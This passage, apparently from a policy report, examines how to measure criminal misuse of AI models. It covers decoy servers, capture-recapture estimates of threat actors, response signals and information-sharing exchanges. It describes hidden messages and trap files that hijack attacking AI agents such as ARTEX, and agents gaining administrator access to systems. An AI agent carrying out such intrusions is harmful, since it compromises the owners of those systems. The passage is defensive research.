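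A detection method can also become less effective even if it stays the same. Reworr and Volkov's hidden messages would probably catch a smaller share of agents today, because models have become more resistant to them. The number of agents attacking an unchanged decoy could therefore rise while the number it detects stays flat.

New decoys have the opposite problem, because more attackers find them over time. OffSeq describes a decoy where requests to use its tools rose from 39 in May 2026 to 877 by mid-July. About 1,000 sources had reached it by then, but only 24 actively exploited it, so one or two persistent visitors could account for much of the rise.

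Counts of attacks on AI software do not measure how often attackers use AI. 林 (2026), in *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令*, reports that hits on Amazon's decoys for AI software rose from about 689,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third, but the people or scripts behind those hits may not have used AI.

Comparing sources helps when they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. If provider bans, decoy sessions and incident investigations all doubled in the same half-year, better detection at one company could not explain all three increases. But three reports based on the same campaign count as only one piece of evidence.

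### What overlap says about unseen cases

Two incomplete lists can give an estimate of how many cases are on neither. Biologists use the same method to count animals, by marking some and seeing how many of the marked ones turn up in a second catch. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers on the two lists and m is the number on both, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ · n₂ / m

Suppose a provider identifies 60 threat actors using its model and incident investigators identify 40, with 12 on both lists. The provider found 12 of the investigators' 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all threat actors using the model, there are 200 in total. The two lists contain 88 different threat actors, so the other 112 would be on neither list.

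This method works only if being on one list doesn't affect a threat actor's chance of being on the other, which is rarely true of attackers. When a provider warns people that its users have attacked them, the victims call in investigators, so more threat actors end up on both lists. If 24 are on both, the estimate falls to 100. Bans can reduce the overlap by stopping attackers before a victim notices anything. If only six are on both, the estimate rises to 400. The true number could be 200 in both examples.

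A group that neither source can detect is a worse problem, because nothing in the lists reveals it. If another 100 skilled threat actors use private models and leave no recognisable trace, the estimate stays at 200 while the true total is 300. Both lists probably over-represent careless attackers, so the estimate is often best treated as a minimum. However, missed matches raise the estimate. If analysts fail to recognise three of the 12 shared threat actors because the lists use different names for them, it rises to 267.

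Real decoys show that such lists can be far from independent. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four imitations of Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. Two were simple and two were more elaborate. In 84 days, 2,793 internet addresses visited them. The simple pair recorded 1,799 of these and the elaborate pair 1,859, so 865 visited both. The formula gives a total of about 3,870 addresses, including nearly 1,100 that visited neither pair.

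That is probably too low. About 65% of the addresses visited only one of the four decoys. If every address had been equally likely to visit each decoy, that share would imply that about 0.4% visited all four, but 8.27% did. Some visitors evidently scanned very widely and others hardly at all, and those who scan little are the easiest to miss. The number of people could still be far below the number of addresses. A single address accounted for 22% of all recorded interactions.

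A third source helps because analysts can then check whether any two lists overlap more than expected. They should also mark each case in which one observer tipped off another. No one has published an estimate of this kind for the threat actors using a particular AI model.

### From a published tool to routine use

The earliest signals are the least reliable, because anyone can publish an attack tool and most tools never attract many criminals. The evidence is much better once several unrelated groups are using a tool, but by then there is less time to prepare. It makes sense to respond to early signals with steps that take little effort and do little harm if the misuse doesn't spread, and to save more demanding steps for later.

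| Signal | Provider | Defender | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool published | Test it with current models and look for its traffic | Learn what traces it leaves | Assess whom it could help |
| Access sold | Cancel stolen keys and tell their owners | Replace exposed keys and cap spending | Investigate sellers |
| Methods taught | Retest safeguards against the method | Test own systems with the method | Follow the same forums over time |
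| First incident | Ban the users, search for related accounts, warn victims | Search old records for the same traces | Publish technical details quickly |
| Use by unrelated groups | Revise the adoption forecast and the risk estimate | Patch exposed systems faster and rehearse a response | Help organisations that have no security staff |
| Routine use | Publish counts by model version and consider limiting access | Make the defences permanent | Measure total harm and decide whether voluntary steps are enough |

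The signals don't always come in this order. Traders had access to DeepSeek-R1 through stolen keys the day after its release, before anyone could have built much with it. Other signals arrive almost together, as when criminals were using ARTEX by August 2026, within weeks of its publication at most. The FBI's alert followed on 13 November. Some attackers had needed less than three hours to gain administrator access, according to Xcelcor's *ArtexPot hacks back the ARTEX AI tool* (2026). A defender who waited for the official alert was about three months late, so at least the low-effort steps in the first row should not depend on one.

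For a small organisation, the right response is usually the same whichever model is involved. Xcelcor recommends that the organisation check which of its systems are reachable from the internet and restrict access to their administration pages.

### When nobody can withdraw the model

The developer of an open-weight model can't see or stop private use, but its commercial agreements with companies that host the model could require them to cooperate with abuse investigations.

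Some use that appears private takes place on other people's machines. Elzer and colleagues report that a search engine for internet-connected devices showed nearly 20,000 exposed Ollama servers, many of which may require no login. An attacker who finds one can use its models at the owner's expense. Decoy servers recorded a great deal of automated probing, as well as attempts to manage the models and use them with agent tools. Owners of real servers can check their logs for the same activity and close off access.

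Decoys like those of Pasquini and colleagues are especially useful for monitoring after release because they don't require any provider's records. The classifier can recognise a new model from a few samples of that model's behaviour, without retraining. A developer could supply these samples on release day, so that decoys could be used to look for the model from the start. Fine-tuned copies may write differently, so the classifier would need separate samples of them.

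Some decoys also attack the attacker's tool. On 28 November 2026, the security company NebuSec published ArtexPot, a set of seven traps for the ARTEX agent. David (2026), in *ARTEX Honeypots*, explains that the traps offer the agent ordinary-looking files. When the agent opened these files in laboratory tests, six of the traps ran NebuSec's code inside ARTEX in 33 of 36 attempts. The code stayed within ARTEX's isolated container, and David warns that the result does not measure success against real criminals. Pasquini and colleagues consider similar methods a form of hacking back, which makes them unsuitable for general use. Attackers can also change their tool once its weakness is public.

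If a government sees misuse of an open-weight model becoming routine, helping people patch their systems does more good than pressing the developer to delete the download page, because existing copies of the model keep working.

### Sharing what each observer knows

When attackers spread their work over several models, each provider receives requests that may look harmless on their own. In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) argue that no single observer will be able to detect such attacks reliably. They propose a common format for alerts about malicious agents and an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, through which AI developers, cloud companies and others would pool warnings and coordinate their response. They base the exchange on the Global Signal Exchange, which is used to share signs of online fraud. *How Durable is Our Visibility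 into AI Cyberattacks?* recommends that governments found such an exchange, because companies otherwise decide for themselves what to reveal.

Both were still proposals in mid-2026, and existing arrangements are looser. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information with one another about threats and vulnerabilities. The same year, CISA published a guide to how companies and government can voluntarily share information about security incidents involving AI. Companies also make individual agreements, as when Anthropic contributed some of its findings on banned accounts to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. These arrangements can help stop a particular attack, but they have not produced a public count of the threat actors using each model.

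A useful shared record would include the model version, the date of first known misuse, the date of discovery and the detection method. It would also include some protected way to recognise the same threat actor in two companies' files. With these, analysts could correct for delays in discovery, distinguish growth in misuse from better detection, and estimate how much misuse no company has detected.

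Sharing would also make the lists less independent, since one member's warning would lead others to the same attacker. The exchange would have to record which member found each case first and whether the others had found it without help. It could also ask members to submit their own counts before seeing anyone else's.
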